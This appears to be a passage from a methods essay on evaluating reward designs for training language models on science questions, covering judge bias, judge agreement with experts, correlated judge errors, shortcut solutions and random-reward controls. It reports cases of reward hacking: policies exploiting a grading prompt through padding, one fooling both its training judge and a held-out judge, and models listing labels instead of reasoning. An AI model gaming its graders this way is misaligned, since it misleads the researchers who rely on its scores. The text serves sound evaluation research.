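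The same reasoning applies to tests of long answers, where the standard error depends on how much scores vary between questions. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure), the standard error of a mean score is 0.9 points on Huang and colleagues' 487 ResearchQA questions and 2.0 on their 100 SQAv2 questions. If scores were not paired by question, RSRL's lead over the average of the criteria would be about two standard errors of the difference on ResearchQA (2.5 points) and well under one on SQAv2 (1.8 points).

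### A test that uses the reward's prompt

None of these intervals accounts for bias in the judge. Chen and colleagues use the same grading prompt to estimate question difficulty, assign the yes-or-no reward, check the final answer in the Dr. SCI reward, and grade GPQA-General. They say Qwen3-4B was the judge during training but don't say which model graded the test.

A policy could therefore raise its test score by learning what the prompt rewards, such as the padding described earlier, without knowing more science.

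Two results suggest this isn't the main source of the free-text gains. The policy trained directly on the yes-or-no verdicts earned high rewards in training, but its GPQA-General score fell to 9.8. Whatever it had learned to exploit didn't work on the test, perhaps because GPQA's reference answers are more specific or because a stronger model applied the prompt. Also, the thinking model's best free-text score, 32.8, came from training with a rule checker, which doesn't use the prompt.

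The comparison between rewards is harder to defend because the plain rubric average doesn't train on this prompt. Without any new training, Chen and colleagues could re-grade the saved answers with another judge and another prompt to check whether the test favors their own reward.

### How well judges agree with experts

A different judge is only useful if it can grade long answers. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 automatic methods on 7,323 pairs of answers to 1,618 questions. The questions came from an online forum and Chinese exams, and about a fifth were in physics, chemistry or biology. Experts compared each pair with a reference answer and chose the better answer or declared a tie. The table shows how often some of the methods matched the experts' decisions, averaged over the English and Chinese parts.

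| Method | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|
| Three other annotators with doctorates | 79.9% |
| o1-mini | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% |
| Counting words shared with the reference answer | 52.6% |
| Choosing the longer answer | 47.7% |

The best model beat simple word counting by only eight points. Model judges were especially bad at recognizing ties. When the experts called a tie, the best judge agreed only 9% of the time in English and 15% in Chinese. A judge that rarely declares ties will report a preference between two equally good models, and that preference may depend on length or style.

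These figures probably understate what a current judge can do, because the judges are old and the test uses pairs chosen for their similar quality. But a team comparing two versions of one policy should also expect answers of similar quality, so the difficulty is realistic. The humans weren't perfect either, so a team should measure how often its experts agree with each other before it blames the judge.

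Judges can also miss obvious damage to an answer. *YESciEval* (D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch, 2025) has models summarize research abstracts to answer a science question, and judges rate each answer from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including correctness, completeness and conciseness. The researchers then damage the answers, subtly or severely, in ways that should lower a particular rating. One altered answer, about nitrogen fixation in the Pacific, contains a sentence about an Olympic basketball final.

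They tested four open models, with 8 billion to more than 120 billion parameters, and found them "unexpectedly fragile" as judges of the damaged answers. They attribute this to optimism bias, a tendency to rate answers too favorably. They define correctness narrowly, as agreement with the supplied abstracts, which can themselves be wrong. Still, any team can use the method by taking a few hundred good answers, changing a unit, a cause or a conclusion in each, and checking whether the judge lowers the score.

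### Nine judges and two votes

Adding judges helps less than one would expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items in the main test had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct.

A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had made independent mistakes, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

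Kohli turns the overlap into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their mistakes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.13 = 2.18. Even an unlimited number of such judges would give only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most closely correlated pair of judges, at 0.60. The correlation was 0.59 between Claude and GPT-4o, and 0.52 between Gemini and GPT-4o. With the average correlation of 0.57, the formula gives a panel of these three 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.57) = 1.4 effective votes. The reference panel in the last section used newer models from the same three companies, so its unanimous verdicts may be much weaker evidence than three independent opinions.

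Groups of people were more independent. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset.

The study covers short classification tasks and a test of which of two responses is better. It doesn't cover long science answers, where Kohli says the correlation may differ. The correlation would be lower if judges can catch different factual errors, or higher if they all reward the same confident style. A team can find out by having its judges and some experts grade the same 200 answers. The team needs the experts anyway, because on three of the four datasets the best single judge clearly beat the panel, and only trusted labels can show which judge is best.

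### Right answers reached by shortcuts

Most of the tests above give full credit for a right final answer, however the model found it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked at the working behind such answers. They count a solution as a hack if it reaches the right answer but uses a guess, a search or a remembered result in place of the step the question was meant to test. They accept a method that differs from the official one if it establishes the answer.

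An automatic detector flagged 2.2% of solutions to ordinary problems, 28.3% to olympiad-level problems and 37.4% to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. It flagged 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers that had earned credit, depending on the model. In chemistry, models often recalled a likely compound and checked only that it fitted the clues. In physics, they often wrote down a remembered formula instead of the required derivation.

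Removing the flagged answers can change which model scores higher. GPT-5.5 led Kimi K3 48.1% to 46.9% on final answers, but trailed it 38.0% to 41.7% once the flagged answers were removed.

The detector makes many mistakes. Ren and colleagues had experts in each field label 300 solutions, and the detector agreed with them on 75%. Out of every 100 solutions, the experts found about 35 hacks. The detector caught about 22 of these and flagged about 11 solutions that the experts considered clean. Ren and colleagues call their reported rates lower bounds because the detector misses so many hacks, but the false alarms nearly offset the misses in this sample. Where hacks are rarer, false alarms could outnumber misses, and the reported rate could be too high.

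The definition is also debatable. In one of their examples, a model must find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It takes the sixth root and tests nearby primes until it finds six with the right product. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because the search replaces the intended number theory. But a number has only one factorization into primes, so the check proves the answer is right, and many scientists would accept the method. Guessing a compound that fits some of the clues is much worse, because another compound might fit them too.

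They also told a model to avoid shortcuts and to abstain if it had no valid derivation. On a set of hard mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3%. Correct answers that the detector classified as clean fell from 41.2% to 35.2%, so almost half of the drop in accuracy came from losing answers with apparently sound work.

Training on final answers could make shortcuts more common. Gupta and Joshi describe models trained on logic puzzles whose checker tested only the predicted labels. The models learned to list the labels instead of working out the rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Nobody has counted shortcuts in Dr. SCI's answers before and after reinforcement learning. An expert could make a rough estimate by reading the working on 100 right answers from each model.

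### Training with random rewards

A model can improve during reinforcement learning even if its reward contains no information. In the study by Shao and colleagues that also used wrong answer keys, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Without the random-reward run, a reader would have attributed the whole 29.1-point gain to the correct rewards.

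The result is surprising because a random reward has a J of zero. Such gains did not carry over to Llama or OLMo. Gupta and Joshi report that even for Qwen, they largely disappeared on a newer test, the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

Shao and colleagues think meaningless rewards can raise a model's test scores because the clipping of updates favors habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. Another group suspects that the model memorized test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) extends this idea, hypothesizing that meaningless rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

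*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the first explanation, arguing that clipping is too weak to act as a hidden training signal and mainly makes the policy's outputs less varied. It also doubts that memorization is the full explanation. It found gains in models outside the Qwen family and links them to how strong the model already is.

More recent evidence also suggests that this effect is not limited to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts in which random tokens replaced the questions. When the prompts kept an instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The outcome was very different when the prompts contained only random tokens. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Because the prompts contained no real questions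 to learn from, training must have brought out an ability that the model already had.

This matters for any paper that credits a new reward with a gain of a few points. The effect may be smaller after extensive fine-tuning, since a model like Dr. SCI's has already learned to reason and to put its answer in a box. Training with Chen and colleagues' yes-or-no judge made their model worse, so reinforcement learning doesn't automatically raise scores in their setup. But they didn't train with random rewards, and the size of the effect on free-text science questions is unknown.

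### A minimum evaluation

Before claiming that a reward improved its model's science answers, a team should compare at least three models: the model before reinforcement learning, one trained with the real reward, and a control trained with a random reward. A good control shuffles the real rewards within each group of rollouts. This keeps each group's set of advantages the same as in normal training, but the advantages no longer depend on which answers were good. If the control gains four points and the model trained with the real reward gains six, the reward's content accounts for about two of the six points. Gupta and Joshi also recommend adding a control that rewards only the answer format, using tests newer than the model, and including more than one model family.

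The judge for the final test should come from a different developer than the training judge and use a different prompt. Neither precaution is enough alone. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that learned to fool its training judge and also fooled a separate judge kept for evaluation. The team should therefore choose the final judge by its agreement with experts and first test it on deliberately damaged answers.

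Experts should also compare some pairs of answers directly, without knowing which model wrote each answer and with the option of calling a tie. In LFQA-E, a comparison took about seven minutes. At that rate, two experts would each need about 23 hours to compare 200 pairs. If they preferred the trained model on 90 pairs and the starting model on 60, and called the other 50 ties, the trained model's net lead would be 15 points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 27. That interval is wide, but it excludes zero, and the result doesn't depend on a model's judgment. Hard science questions will take longer than seven minutes, so the team may have to compare fewer pairs.

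Answer length needs a separate control because rubric training can more than double it. The simplest method is to repeat the comparison with the same word limit for both models. A statistical adjustment for length takes fewer resources, but it can remove a real improvement if the extra length comes from a necessary step. If the trained model wins only without the limit, the team should report that too, since readers may not want the extra text.

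Finally, the team should report a paired confidence interval for every difference. It can resample the questions with replacement a few thousand times, recompute the difference each time and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. It should also repeat the training with at least two or three seeds and publish the score for every question, so others can compare their own models with the same answers.
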